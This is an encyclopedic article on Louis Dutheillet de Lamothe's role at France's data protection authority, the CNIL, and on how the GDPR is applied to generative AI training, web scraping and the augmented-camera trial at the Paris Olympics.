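# Louis Dutheillet de Lamothe on the CNIL, the GDPR and regulating generative AI

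## Louis Dutheillet de Lamothe and the CNIL's response to ChatGPT

Louis Dutheillet de Lamothe is a French jurist and a member of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser. In April 2020 he became secretary general of the CNIL (Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés), France's independent data protection authority, where he ran the staff. The CNIL, founded in 1978, advises, inspects and sanctions. He was secretary general when the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and during the first years of debate over how European data protection law applies to generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound from a user's instruction.

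He made few recorded statements on AI. The fullest come from a hearing of just over an hour before Paris councillors and city officials on 27 September 2024. The minutes, Ville de Paris' *5 ans après le rapport de 2018, quelles évolutions pour l'IA ?* (2024), contain errors. They misspell his name throughout as "Dutheillet de la Mothe". They record him mentioning a "service fluvial", a river department, which the CNIL does not have, and a "High Tech" sandbox for education, where he must have meant "EdTech". They also record him describing the first two batches of the CNIL's how-to sheets (its non-binding recommendations on developing AI lawfully) as still out for consultation, although the CNIL (2024) had published its first recommendations in final form that June. The minutes are clear enough on his general views but less reliable on individual figures and technical terms, and where a CNIL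 document covers the same point, it is the better source.

### Career

Dutheillet de Lamothe was born in 1983 and studied at the École normale supérieure and Sciences Po, then at ENA, the school that trained France's senior civil servants, in the class of 2008–2010. *Mr Louis Dutheillet de Lamothe*, a speaker's biography for a conference in June 2024, lists his posts at the Conseil d'État: rapporteur, preparing cases for decision; head of the legal research centre; and public rapporteur in a chamber that hears disputes, specialising in planning and environmental law. A public rapporteur tells the court in open session how he thinks it should rule, but does not vote. He moved to the CNIL on 11 April 2020.

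His predecessor, Jean Lessi, had followed almost the same career path (ENA, the same research centre, public rapporteur), according to *Jean Lessi*, a biography published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The job of managing the CNIL's engineers and lawyers therefore went to an administrative judge in his thirties twice in a row. This fits what Dutheillet de Lamothe told the Paris councillors, that the authority looks at AI through a legal prism.

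He was still secretary general on 1 January 2025. By 2 June 2025 Vincent Villette held the post.

### Who decides at the CNIL

According to the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025), its formal positions are decided by its eighteen commissioners, who include high court judges, members of parliament and outside experts. The president sets the agenda for their weekly meetings, where they adopt opinions on draft laws and decrees as well as "soft law" (guidelines, reference documents and recommendations). A separate panel of five commissioners, which the CNIL's president cannot chair, imposes fines. The secretary general is not a member of either body but can speak at their meetings when the person presiding calls on him.

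Marie-Laure Denis has been president of the CNIL since February 2019. The head of state reappointed her for five years in January 2024, after hearings before the law committees of both houses of parliament (CNIL, 2024). She can delegate her signature to the secretary general for a fixed list of acts. The list in the *Décision du 2 juin 2025 portant délégation de signature* (CNIL, 2025), which names Villette, includes closing an inspection, extending the deadline in a formal notice, giving a written opinion to an organisation that consults the CNIL before a risky project, dealings with other European authorities, hiring, pay, budget and contracts. It does not include adopting a recommendation or fining a company. That decision replaced one of June 2022, so the terms under Dutheillet de Lamothe may have differed in detail.

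The AI policy of Dutheillet de Lamothe's years at the CNIL was the authority's rather than his own. Denis presented the authority's thinking to deputies in September 2023. In *Intelligence artificielle et protection des données personnelles*, Denis (2023) called ChatGPT the first generative AI for the general public and expected a revolution from such tools. Dutheillet de Lamothe's own influence was through the staff, and there is a little evidence of it. In the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2023* (2024), he and his deputy, Mathias Moulin, co-signed a text on the authority's reorganisation, which named the new AI department as one of its first steps. A year later, the two men wrote that even this reorganisation had begun at Denis's request. The only sentence on generative AI printed under Dutheillet de Lamothe's name alone in the 2024 report is about administration. He wrote that the reorganisation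 should help the CNIL cope with the technology's faster spread and with new European laws on data.

The same pages describe the CNIL's own experiments with AI, which did fall within his job. LIAN, built with help from the research institute Inria, runs a first automatic check on the internal data-transfer rules that multinationals submit for approval. Another project uses language models to identify which articles of the law European authorities have cited in their sanctions.

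### What the GDPR requires

The relevant law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a name or a meter number that can be traced to a household. Anyone who collects or uses such data must define a specific purpose in advance and take only the data they need for it (data minimisation). They also need one of six legal bases for the processing. The best known is consent. Another, legitimate interest, permits processing without consent if the interest is lawful, the processing is necessary, and people's rights do not outweigh the interest. People have the right to know about the processing, object to it, see their data, have errors corrected and, in some cases, have the data erased.

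Dutheillet de Lamothe's example for the councillors was Linky, France's smart electricity meter. It had a respectable purpose, since better knowledge of consumption helps to balance the network. But detailed readings reveal who uses how much electricity and when, and people complained. The CNIL accepted the scheme but served formal notice on the operators to adjust its settings, and Linky continued. (In the minutes he credits the change to the "principe d'utilisation", which is not a principle of data protection law. He almost certainly said "minimisation".) He concluded that a public body should build the constraints in from the start, in conversation with the regulator.

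Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, fit these rules badly. Developers train them on huge quantities of text, much of it copied from the web and full of people's names, before anyone knows all the ways customers will use the models. When ChatGPT appeared, it was still an open question how to define the purpose of this data use, and how much data was too much when performance improves with quantity. Italy's data protection authority was the first to press these questions.

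### The first reaction to ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's counterpart to the CNIL, issued an emergency order forbidding OpenAI to process Italian users' data. Félicien Vallet, the head of the CNIL's AI department, presented the case to a Paris audience two months later. His *IA génératives* (Vallet, 2023) summarises the Garante's four doubts: OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data went into training, its legal basis for building the model was unclear, some of what ChatGPT produced about people was false, and nothing checked users' ages.

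On 12 April, after talks, the Garante gave OpenAI a list of conditions for lifting the ban, to be met by the end of the month. On 28 April it acknowledged nine measures, and ChatGPT became available again. OpenAI now explained its processing, let users and non-users object to it, asked users to declare their age, and offered to erase inaccurate data. It told the Garante that it could not correct such data inside the model.

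Vallet's slides divide the problem into three layers, which helps to show how much the Italian settlement left open. The first is the training data, which he puts at some 570 gigabytes from discussion forums, newspapers, universities and public institutions. The second is the model trained on it, which may still contain personal data in some form. The third is the interface, where users type and read. In Vallet's judgement, the Garante had concentrated on the interface, which was also where a company could act quickly, with notices, forms and filters. He suggested a comparison with search engines, which must hide certain results about a person on request. A filter on a chatbot's answers could do something similar without changing the model. He thought the comparison was limited, because a search engine builds an index, while a language model has any number of uses.

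In France, people began to file complaints against OpenAI with the CNIL after the Italian order, and the CNIL opened an investigation. It could do so because OpenAI was not then covered by the "one-stop shop", the GDPR mechanism that sends a company's cross-border cases to the authority of the country where it has its main European base. Every national authority was free to act, and they risked reaching 27 different answers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which those authorities agree common positions, therefore set up a ChatGPT task force.

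Its report, published in May 2024, gave preliminary views without reaching a verdict on OpenAI. The authorities said that a developer cannot cite technical impossibility to justify failing to meet the GDPR's requirements, which bears directly on what OpenAI had told the Garante about corrections. They also said that a company may not use its terms of service to shift responsibility for compliance onto users, and that it must tell them plainly that the output can be wrong, since people are likely to take it as fact. They described possible safeguards for copying personal data from the web for training, but left the largest question, whether legitimate interest can justify the practice, to the national investigations.

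In his remarks in Paris, Dutheillet de Lamothe did not mention the Italian order or the French complaints, which had been with his staff for over a year. He called ChatGPT's release a thunderclap. Specialists had known that such systems would leave the laboratory, he said, but now everyone could see one working. He insisted that the CNIL's work on AI had begun before ChatGPT. Organisations had been calling for years about software that sorts CVs, cameras that analyse behaviour, and medical images used to train diagnostic tools.

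### The AI department and the plan of May 2023

The dates support his account. The CNIL (2023) announced its AI department on 26 January 2023, two months before the Italian order, without mentioning ChatGPT. It cited the coming AI Act, the EU law that regulates AI according to risk, and a stream of questions about the databases on which developers train their systems. The department's five lawyers and engineers were to build up expertise, advise other departments and help them investigate complaints. The CNIL also announced recommendations on training databases and expressly left the trained models for later, a division that ChatGPT soon made hard to maintain.

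The CNIL's action plan, *Artificial intelligence* (2023), followed on 16 May. It extended the CNIL's work to generative AI and set out four strands.

The first strand was to understand the systems and their effects on people. The unknowns the CNIL listed included copying from the web, what happens to the text users type into a chatbot, bias, and new kinds of security failure. Its innovation laboratory had already published a set of articles on generative AI in April. The second strand was to guide developers, mainly through the future how-to sheets. The third was to support French and European companies and researchers, with close advice to selected projects. The fourth was to audit and control AI systems. The CNIL promised to develop a tool for examining them before and after their release, and named its inspection priorities for 2023: augmented cameras (cameras linked to software that analyses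 their images), fraud-detection algorithms, and the complaints it had received, including those against OpenAI.

Sixteen months later, Dutheillet de Lamothe gave the councillors his own version. He said the CNIL had wanted to understand the systems, guide the people using them, clarify the law, and audit the systems to rate how well they respected fundamental rights. He said the auditing was surely the hardest part. He then summed up the work in four verbs (understand, guide, support and codify), leaving out auditing.

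The list of verbs is limited evidence, because the minutes are faulty and he was speaking to a city that wanted help, but the rest of the hearing supports the same reading. Pénélope Komites, the deputy mayor who chaired it, asked what auditing meant in practice and when it happened. She was told that it was still in its infancy. The minutes attribute this reply to Komites herself, which must be a mistake, since the speaker goes on to hand over to "the head of department", Vallet. The speaker was most likely Dutheillet de Lamothe. Vallet then explained that inspectors could check ordinary GDPR duties on site, but that forming a sound view of an opaque system was harder, and that the CNIL was only beginning to examine systems in advance. He wanted to dispel the idea that the CNIL had a super-toolbox of algorithms.

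Later documents are consistent with this. In the 2024 annual report, Denis still listed a method and tools for checking AI systems among the aims for 2025–2028. The CNIL's *Artificial intelligence* page dates the launch of PANAME, a joint project to develop a tool for auditing the privacy of AI models, to 26 June 2025, more than two years after the plan. Villette was secretary general by then.

Staffing must be part of the explanation. The department opened with five people and, by Dutheillet de Lamothe's count, still had five in September 2024. The CNIL had grown by almost 45 per cent since the GDPR came into application, to 288 posts in 2023, so the money had largely gone elsewhere. Émile Meunier, a Green councillor, asked how the authority could compete with Google's salaries. He was told that it could not, but that some recruits gave up the chance to double their pay because they wanted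 to work in public service, and others came for about three years, knowing that private employers would value the experience. Dutheillet de Lamothe regarded those departures as part of the attraction. Vallet said he would be content if his staff stayed for two years.

### The sandbox: Nantes and its water

The CNIL had too few specialists to advise everyone at length, so each year it selected a few projects for close legal and technical advice through a programme called a "sandbox". Unlike sandboxes in some other fields, the programme does not temporarily exempt participants from the rules. The 2021 round covered health, with 12 projects, and the 2022 round covered education, with 10. The 2023 theme was AI in public services, and participants included the Nantes metropolitan authority, with a project on water consumption.

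Water data is a good test of the GDPR because it seems harmless, yet a utility's records tie consumption to a name and an address. Elsewhere in the hearing, Dutheillet de Lamothe imagined a system trained on such records that, when asked about a particular woman, would reveal her consumption, address and meter code. He was not describing Nantes, but any city with a similar idea has to decide whether it wants to help households save water or to forecast demand, for which district totals might be enough. It also has to work out whether the system needs names at all, what legal basis a public utility has for reusing billing data, and how residents could object.

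In the CNIL's support programmes, as he described them, CNIL staff and the project team agree on a list of such points, meet every two weeks or every month, and deal with them one by one. The project has to be mature enough, and the applicant must commit its own staff. Afterwards the CNIL publishes the lessons for others to use, which matters because the programme reaches a handful of bodies a year, while the CNIL answers about 1,500 requests for advice. The process is also slow. The CNIL announced its support for the public-service projects in November 2023 and published the results on 18 April 2025, so a city with a similar plan had to wait nearly a year and a half for the written advice.

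The sandbox does not confer immunity either. One official asked whether it could serve as a binding ruling, like those the French tax administration gives. Dutheillet de Lamothe said that no law allowed the CNIL to do this. He offered good faith instead, saying that if a court later found the CNIL's advice wrong, the authority would explain this to those who had followed it, give them time to change, and not fine them.

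### The price of keeping data in-house

He told the city that, for the most sensitive services, such as municipal police and social welfare, the CNIL encourages public bodies to run AI on their own computers rather than in a cloud that an outside company controls, although this costs more. He described a project at a ministry he did not name to spot people's difficulties in a mass of sensitive data. The quote to begin training a secure in-house system was about €250,000, compared with €32,000 for the cloud.

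The CNIL's suggestion was to share. Four ministries would pay for one common core, a system that each would then train further for its own needs, and each would pay about €50,000. The figures do not quite add up, since an even split of €250,000 is €62,500, and four times €50,000 is only €200,000. He may have been rounding, or the minutes may be at fault. The argument survives either way:

| Option | Cost to each ministry | Extra cost over the cloud |
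|---|---|---|
| Cloud | €32,000 | none |
| In-house, alone | €250,000 | €218,000 |
| In-house, four sharing, his figure | €50,000 | €18,000 |
| In-house, four sharing, even split | €62,500 | €30,500 |

A ministry might well pay one and a half times or twice the cloud price for confidentiality, though it would never pay almost eight times as much. He thought groups of cities could do the same, and that ministries and large companies might then copy them.

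He acknowledged that pooling gives more people access to data, which increases the risks. When companies want to pool their data on the same machines, the CNIL advises them to find another way. Yet in his example, the four ministries' data would sit on shared servers. The two pieces of advice are compatible only if the ministries share the hardware and core system while each keeps its own data, and anything it has trained on that data, inaccessible to the other three. This condition does not appear in the minutes. The separation would also cost money, which the €50,000 may or may not include.

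## Training AI models on personal data

Dutheillet de Lamothe told the Paris councillors in September 2024 that AI systems keep personal data in memory. He said that when this data comes out again, an algorithm is reproducing what it learned, though it looks like a leak. According to the Ville de Paris minutes, he had read in the press that ChatGPT was giving out one company's whole programs on the other side of the world. His other example was the imaginary model that reveals a woman's water records.

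The technical word for this is memorisation. He spoke as if every model did it, which is an overstatement. A trained model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and does not normally contain records that someone could look up. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), Europe's data protection authorities wrote that people can extract personal data from some models, or find it by accident, and that each model needs its own assessment.

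Water records would be risky to train on, though. The CNIL's *AI system development* (2026), a summary of its how-to sheets, lists precise, rare or duplicated training data among its warning signs. A meter code is unique to one household, and a customer's name and address recur on every bill.

### Four batches of guidance

The CNIL published the first batch of how-to sheets in French on 8 April 2024 (the English announcement followed in June) and the last in July 2025.

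| Date | Subjects | Main positions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2024 | Purpose, data minimisation, retention, reuse of databases | Developers may train on very large datasets if they select the data with care |
| 7 February 2025 | Informing people, handling their rights | A general notice can be enough when the developer cannot contact people |
| 19 June 2025 | Legitimate interest, web scraping | Both are possible without consent, with safeguards |
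| 22 July 2025 | Status of models, security, annotation (labelling training data) | Developers must assess whether their model falls under the GDPR |

Dutheillet de Lamothe left the post before the last two batches were published. The consultation that led to them ran from 10 June to 1 October 2024, while he was still in the post, and covered seven draft sheets and a questionnaire about AI models.

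### The water model, step by step

A city water utility that wants to train a model on its customers' records must first define a purpose. The CNIL rejects "the development and improvement of an AI system" as too broad, but finding leaks from unusual consumption would probably be specific enough. Developers of general-purpose models object that they cannot foresee every use. The CNIL lets them describe the type of model and its technical capabilities instead, but the utility would not need that flexibility because its model has a specific use.

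A public utility would normally rely on its public-interest task as the legal basis for training, provided that a law or decree gives it such a task and the training contributes to it. It collected the records to send out bills, so it must also check that the new use is compatible with that purpose, considering the link between the two purposes, the kind of data, the consequences for customers and the safeguards.

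A private operator would rely on legitimate interest, which has three conditions. The first is the interest itself, and the CNIL accepts a commercial one if it is lawful, precise and real. The second is necessity, which the operator fails if district totals would reveal the leaks just as well. The third is a balancing test that takes account of people's reasonable expectations. A customer might expect the company to look for leaks in her readings, but she would hardly expect a chatbot to give out her address.

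Data minimisation removes most of the danger in Dutheillet de Lamothe's example. A leak detector does not need names, addresses or meter codes, and a model cannot memorise names that are not in its training data, although a long series of detailed readings may still point to one household. The CNIL recommends starting with a small trial, perhaps with synthetic data, and advises against deep learning where a technique that uses less personal data gives a similar result. The utility must also decide when to delete the training data.

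The utility then has to inform its customers. The CNIL excuses developers from contacting people individually when that would take a disproportionate effort, but a utility that sends every customer a bill could hardly claim this. It should leave a reasonable amount of time between the notice and the training, because people find it harder to exercise their rights once the model exists.

Those rights are fairly simple to respect in the training dataset, where staff can find a customer's record and show it to her, correct it or delete it, but much harder to respect in the model. If the utility finds that the model has memorised her data, it must tell her and should show her the outputs that contain it. If it can neither confirm this nor rule it out, it should say so. When she asks for correction or erasure, the CNIL expects the developer to retrain the model by default, but lets it group requests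 and take up to three months. A developer who can show that retraining is disproportionate may filter the output instead, if the filters work well enough. The CNIL prefers filters based on general rules to a list of names, so the utility might block anything that looks like a meter code.

The CNIL thinks attackers are more likely to target the backups, interfaces and other software around a model than the model itself. The utility's biggest security risk may therefore be the extra copy of the billing records it made for training.

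### Showing that a model is anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a developer has much to gain from showing that its model is anonymous. The EDPB requires that the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, deliberately or not, both be insignificant. This must be true for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. A leak detector might meet these conditions, but a model designed to answer questions about named customers never can.

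A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to produce evidence. It documents which sources it chose, what it removed, and whether it used training methods that limit memorisation, such as differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record changes the model much. It then attacks its own model, for example by trying to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data (a membership inference attack) or by trying to reconstruct the data itself. The EDPB warned that passing these tests is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tried, so a better attack could undo the claim of anonymity. It also allowed authorities to expect different levels of testing for a public model and one that only employees can use.

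In its last batch, the CNIL (2025) also suggested enclosing a model that is not anonymous in a system with robust protections. The developer prevents users from reaching or copying the model, restricts who may query it and filters the answers. If the system withstands systematic attacks, its use may in some cases fall outside the GDPR. This can work for a utility that runs the model on its own servers, but it does little for a company that publishes its model for download, because the data is still in the parameters and anyone with direct access can bypass the filter.

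If a model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects a buyer, such as a city, to check that the developer did not process that data unlawfully. If the developer has made the model anonymous, any earlier unlawful processing should not affect the model's later use.

### Collecting data from the web

Developers of large language models scrape text from the web, including text about people they have no relationship with. The CNIL does not regard web scraping as unlawful in itself, and it allows private developers to rely on legitimate interest as a legal basis.

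The CNIL treats some safeguards as compulsory under the minimisation principle. Developers must decide in advance what data they will collect, filter out what they do not need, and delete irrelevant personal data as soon as they find it. They must also not scrape sites that refuse it through a robots.txt file, which tells automated programs which pages to avoid, or a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop such programs.

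Other safeguards depend on the risk. A developer may need to exclude health forums and similar sites by default, collect only what people can read without an account, replace names with codes immediately, or let people object without giving a reason before training starts. The CNIL says none of these is compulsory by itself, but a developer may fail the balancing test without them.

### Innovation, privacy and the consultation

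Dutheillet de Lamothe did not want people to say in twenty years that the United States has the GAFA (Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon) while Europe has the GDPR. He called this a caricature and said that Europe could have the world's strongest data protection and still be competitive. He came close to conceding the first part later in the hearing, when he said that France trained good AI engineers but the rest of the world poached them, and that the country depended on a few large foreign companies for browsers, operating systems and search engines. He did not blame data protection law for either problem. He thought that the spread of AI among the French would depend on a French ChatGPT.

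Some companies saw the CNIL's rules as an obstacle. According to the CNIL's *Synthèse des contributions* (2025), 43 of the 62 responses to the consultation came from businesses, trade bodies and law or consulting firms, and three from civil society associations. Some respondents feared that requiring a "real and present" interest would hold back research and new ventures. Several opposed compulsory filtering before collection. They also asked what data could count as irrelevant for a general-purpose model, and argued that a right to object without giving a reason went beyond the GDPR.

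The CNIL replied that its criteria did not prevent research or new activities. It accepted that some filtering was technically difficult, but concluded that developers who could not filter out children's or sensitive data must avoid the kinds of site that contain it. It kept the wider right to object as an optional safeguard. Industry won one point outright when the CNIL shelved a planned voluntary register of organisations that scrape data for AI. But the CNIL also made respect for robots.txt and CAPTCHAs compulsory, which the draft had not done.

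Privacy advocates wanted stricter rules. Some respondents wanted to ban scraping for AI or require consent for it, and many said that nobody who posted online before ChatGPT could have expected their posts to be scraped for AI. The CNIL answered that what people can expect depends on the case.

One association argued that developers cannot distinguish sensitive data, or the data of people who have objected, from everything else they hold, and that they should not process people's online data on a large scale until they can. People can hardly exercise their rights of access and erasure if a developer cannot find their data. The CNIL largely accepts the premise. It wrote in January 2026 that, with current techniques, it is generally impossible to identify everything a model has memorised about a particular person. Its solution is for developers to exclude risky sites, inform people and take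 objections before training, and to retrain or filter afterwards. That is a fair answer for models that have not yet been trained, but it helps much less when someone discovers that an existing model has memorised her data, since a filter only hides it.

### A promise without the force of law

Dutheillet de Lamothe said developers had told the CNIL that they did not know whether their work was legal, and that they worried someone would declare it illegal and their bank would cut off their funding. He told them that the CNIL would consider them compliant if they respected the protections in its guide. If case law changed, they would get the same warning and time to adapt as those who had followed its individual advice. He preferred to publish a guide quickly, even with some mistakes, rather than make developers wait a long time for a perfect one.

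Dutheillet de Lamothe said the CNIL would not fine anyone for following its advice. This assurance is weaker than a *rescrit*, a binding tax ruling that protects a taxpayer who follows it even if the tax office misread the law. He said the CNIL had no legal power to issue an equivalent. He was describing the authority's attitude and could not guarantee the outcome, because he had no seat on the panel that imposes fines.

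The promise also could not bind a court or anyone else outside the CNIL. Individuals can sue a developer for compensation under the GDPR regardless of the CNIL's guide. If a developer falls under another country's authority through the one-stop shop, that authority may interpret the law differently. For an investor, the guide lowers the risk of a French fine but leaves the other risks roughly unchanged.

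It is unclear whether the CNIL has sanctioned any AI developer over model training since then. Its guidance up to January 2026 mentions no such case, but this is weak evidence because authorities do not announce fines in guidance.

### His forecast about Europe

He predicted that the European bodies would take longer than the CNIL and would disagree with it on some point on page 65 of its guide, and that a court would contradict page 14.

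He was half right about the timing. The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December 2024, less than three months after he spoke and six months before the CNIL finished its own sheet on legitimate interest. The Irish authority had requested the opinion on 4 September, and the GDPR gives the EDPB eight weeks to answer such a request, plus six for complex matters. The EDPB had no such deadline for its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), and, as he had expected, it was slower. The draft appeared in July 2026, more than a year after the CNIL's sheet on the subject. Comments closed on 30 October, according to Rijo's *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (2026).

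There has been less disagreement than he foresaw, partly because the CNIL adjusted its text. It adopted the EDPB's criteria for reasonable expectations and added a right to erasure from training data to its list of safeguards. The opinion also confirmed that developers can rely on legitimate interest and set out the same three-part test. Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues at the law firm Bird & Bird wrote in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that organisations welcomed the confirmation but had hoped for more practical solutions.

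The EDPB and the CNIL still differ on some details. The EDPB's ChatGPT task force had rejected technical impossibility as an excuse, but in *AI and GDPR* (2025) the CNIL accepted that cost or technical impossibility may sometimes justify refusing a person's request. The two positions are compatible if the right behind the request itself has limits, but the CNIL's is more favourable to developers.

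Sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, is another example. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on processing it applies to search engines only within their responsibilities, powers and capabilities. The CNIL extended this reasoning to developers whose scraping tools do not target such data. Critics replied that the court had given weight to search engines' role in informing the public. In its draft, the EDPB partly supports the CNIL, saying that the judgment "can be relevant" but that each developer must analyse its own case.

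The CNIL forbids scraping websites that object to it, while the summary of the EDPB's draft lists excluding them among the measures a developer could take. Zyte, a company that sells scraping tools, objects even to the EDPB's version. In *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, it criticises turning a rudimentary, thirty-year-old web standard into a legal barrier and predicts that this will accidentally create monopolies. EPIC, an American privacy group, asked the EDPB to go further.

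### Rewriting the GDPR for AI

Legislators may settle some of these questions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other laws. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

A new Article 88bis in their text would let organisations develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the right to object would remain, and so would the balancing test, because it is part of that legal basis. Sensitive data could appear in training data only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output. On this reading, the article would write much of the CNIL's position into law.

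In *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies*, by contrast, the privacy organisation noyb argues that the article would presume that companies' interests prevail, with no real new safeguards. If noyb is right, the article would go well beyond the CNIL, which refuses to say in general whether training passes the test. The dispute is over whether authorities could still find, in a particular case, that people's rights outweigh a developer's interest. Cornelißen's account suggests that they could, though a company would no doubt cite the new article against them.

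White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states kept the definition of personal data but added an article on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who could not identify the people behind it. The water utility could then give coded records to an outside developer, and the GDPR would not cover that developer's own use of them. A contractor working on the utility's behalf would still have to comply.

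None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position. noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI article. Both accounts may be right, since Germany's reported objections concerned cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment. The European Parliament plans to settle its position in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that its camps were still far apart in early October. Negotiations with the member states cannot start until the camps agree.

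## AI analysis of public cameras before and after the Paris Olympics

The CNIL allowed developers to train AI on personal data without waiting for a new law, but it held that nobody could use software that analyses street camera footage for the police until Parliament had authorised it. Dutheillet de Lamothe told the Paris councillors that cameras came up constantly in the CNIL's work with local authorities.

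An augmented camera is usually an ordinary CCTV camera with analysis software attached. An operator marks out a zone on the picture or sets a threshold, such as a group of more than ten people with over five per square metre. The software sends an alert when someone enters the zone or the crowd passes the threshold. A person in the control room then looks at the image and decides what to do.

Facial recognition measures a person's face to identify them, whereas an augmented camera can report that someone has walked into a railway tunnel without establishing who they are. The CNIL considers facial recognition especially risky because a face is permanent, the technology could end anonymity in public, and its error rates can vary with gender and skin colour. The GDPR and the AI Act have special rules for such biometric systems. But footage of an unnamed passer-by is still personal data, so data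 protection law covers augmented cameras too.

### Three kinds of use

In its July 2022 position on augmented cameras, the CNIL wrote that software for spotting suspicious or criminal behaviour changes the degree and the nature of remote surveillance in the street. According to ActuIA's *La CNIL publie sa position sur le déploiement des caméras augmentées*, it also asked public authorities to limit the cameras to the most legitimate uses, since too many would change people's relationship to public space.

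Two years later, Dutheillet de Lamothe presented this position to the councillors as three categories. Some uses are impossible until a law authorises them, as he said CCTV had been until 1995. Others need a formal act of the local council. The Ville de Paris minutes garble the third category, but he must have meant that the ordinary GDPR rules are enough for the remaining uses. That was the CNIL's position on anonymous statistics in 2022, and the CNIL's *Synthèse des références juridiques applicables* (2024) confirms it. The minutes have him saying that in these cases the GDPR's rules will be respected, "Business As Usual", only through laws, which would make this category the same as the first.

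The category depends on the purpose, so the same software can fall into any of the three. Suppose a city counts the people on a pavement. If the police use the count to send a patrol when the crowd gets too dense, the city needs a law. If the count keeps a traffic light green until everyone has crossed, the city probably needs an act of the council. If planners use a month of totals to decide which pavements to widen, the GDPR's ordinary rules are enough. Dutheillet de Lamothe gave much the same example of the third category, counting passers-by to plan changes in how people get around.

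The CNIL gives fly-tipping as an example of the first category. A city may not run software on its street cameras to catch people dumping rubbish unless a law allows it, whether the aim is to intervene immediately or to start proceedings.

The second category exists because of the right to object. A camera films everyone who passes and cannot leave out the people who have objected. A public body acting within the responsibilities the law gives it may set the right aside by a formal act, if it justifies the system and adds safeguards. It cannot do so for policing, because the constitution reserves the rules on policing for Parliament.

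Statistical uses can be exempt from the right to object without such an act, for instance if objections would make the figures unreliable. The results must be anonymous totals, and the system must not keep the images or be used to make immediate decisions. The CNIL accepts that a metro operator can count passengers and show people on the platform which trains are least full. This use is close to the limit because passengers act on the information immediately, but the operator only displays it.

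### The Olympics law

Some cities and transport operators were already using such software, with uncertain legality, when Parliament passed the law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics. Its Article 10 set up a trial. It let the police, gendarmes, fire services, municipal police and the security staff of SNCF (the national railway) and RATP (the Paris transport operator) use augmented cameras at sporting, recreational and cultural events. The event had to be particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. A decree limited the software to detecting eight things:

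- abandoned objects
- weapons
- people or vehicles going the wrong way
- people or vehicles in a forbidden or sensitive zone
- someone on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- excessive crowd density
- fires

The law banned facial recognition, every other use of biometric data, and automated matching with any other personal data, including police files. An alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about a person, so staff had to check each one. The prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each deployment, for a month at a time. The trial was to end on 31 March 2025. More than sixty deputies challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), but the trial went ahead.

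The CNIL had asked for a specific law and for the exclusion of facial recognition, and it got both. It gave formal opinions on the bill in December 2022 and on the decree in June 2023. The interior ministry then also gave up the option of using drones and of using software that keeps learning while in use.

The CNIL also advised around ten companies interested in the ministry's contract. Its staff discussed the companies' designs with them and asked what data had trained the software and whether it might be biased.

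Dutheillet de Lamothe said on France Inter radio on 2 March 2024 that the trial should show whether the tool was useful, and that the CNIL would be present throughout. He was speaking three days before the first test in real conditions, at a Depeche Mode concert in Paris. His remarks come from a reposted article, Nouveau Monde's *JO de 2024 à Paris*, so his exact words are less certain than they would be from a recording.

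The CNIL kept the second promise. Its staff attended the concert, and it carried out six inspections during the Games and three afterwards, according to the Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025). The inspections covered the ministry, the two software suppliers, SNCF and RATP. The files were still open in February 2025, but the CNIL told the senators that the systems had generally been used only for the purposes set out in the law.

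### Results of the trial

It is harder to tell whether the tool was useful. The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), covers its use by the Paris police, SNCF, RATP and the city of Cannes. Together they ran the software on about 800 cameras at some thirty events, at a cost of around €0.9 million. In the table, RATP's figures are for the Olympics and those of the Paris police are for the Paralympics.

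| Event | Committee's verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden zone | Broadly satisfactory | RATP: 1,222 correct alerts, 324 false |
| Wrong direction | Broadly satisfactory | Paris police: 21 alerts, none false |
| Crowd density | Broadly satisfactory | RATP: 305 correct, 41 false |
| Crowd movement | Uncertain | Paris police: 2 alerts, none false |
| Abandoned object | Uneven | RATP: 42 correct, 151 false |
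| Weapon | Uneven | Cannes only: many false alerts, some improvement later |
| Fire | Very unsatisfactory | Paris police: 7 alerts, 3 false |
| Person on the ground | Very unsatisfactory | Paris police dropped it before live use |

Some errors occurred because the camera image is flat, so the head and shoulders of someone standing safely on a platform can appear to be over the track. Others came from poor recognition. In Cannes the software flagged a pavement as a fallen person, and its weapon detector reacted to someone scratching their nose. It missed some guns carried by police officers, though at the Christmas market it detected soldiers' rifles and a toy gun from the funfair.

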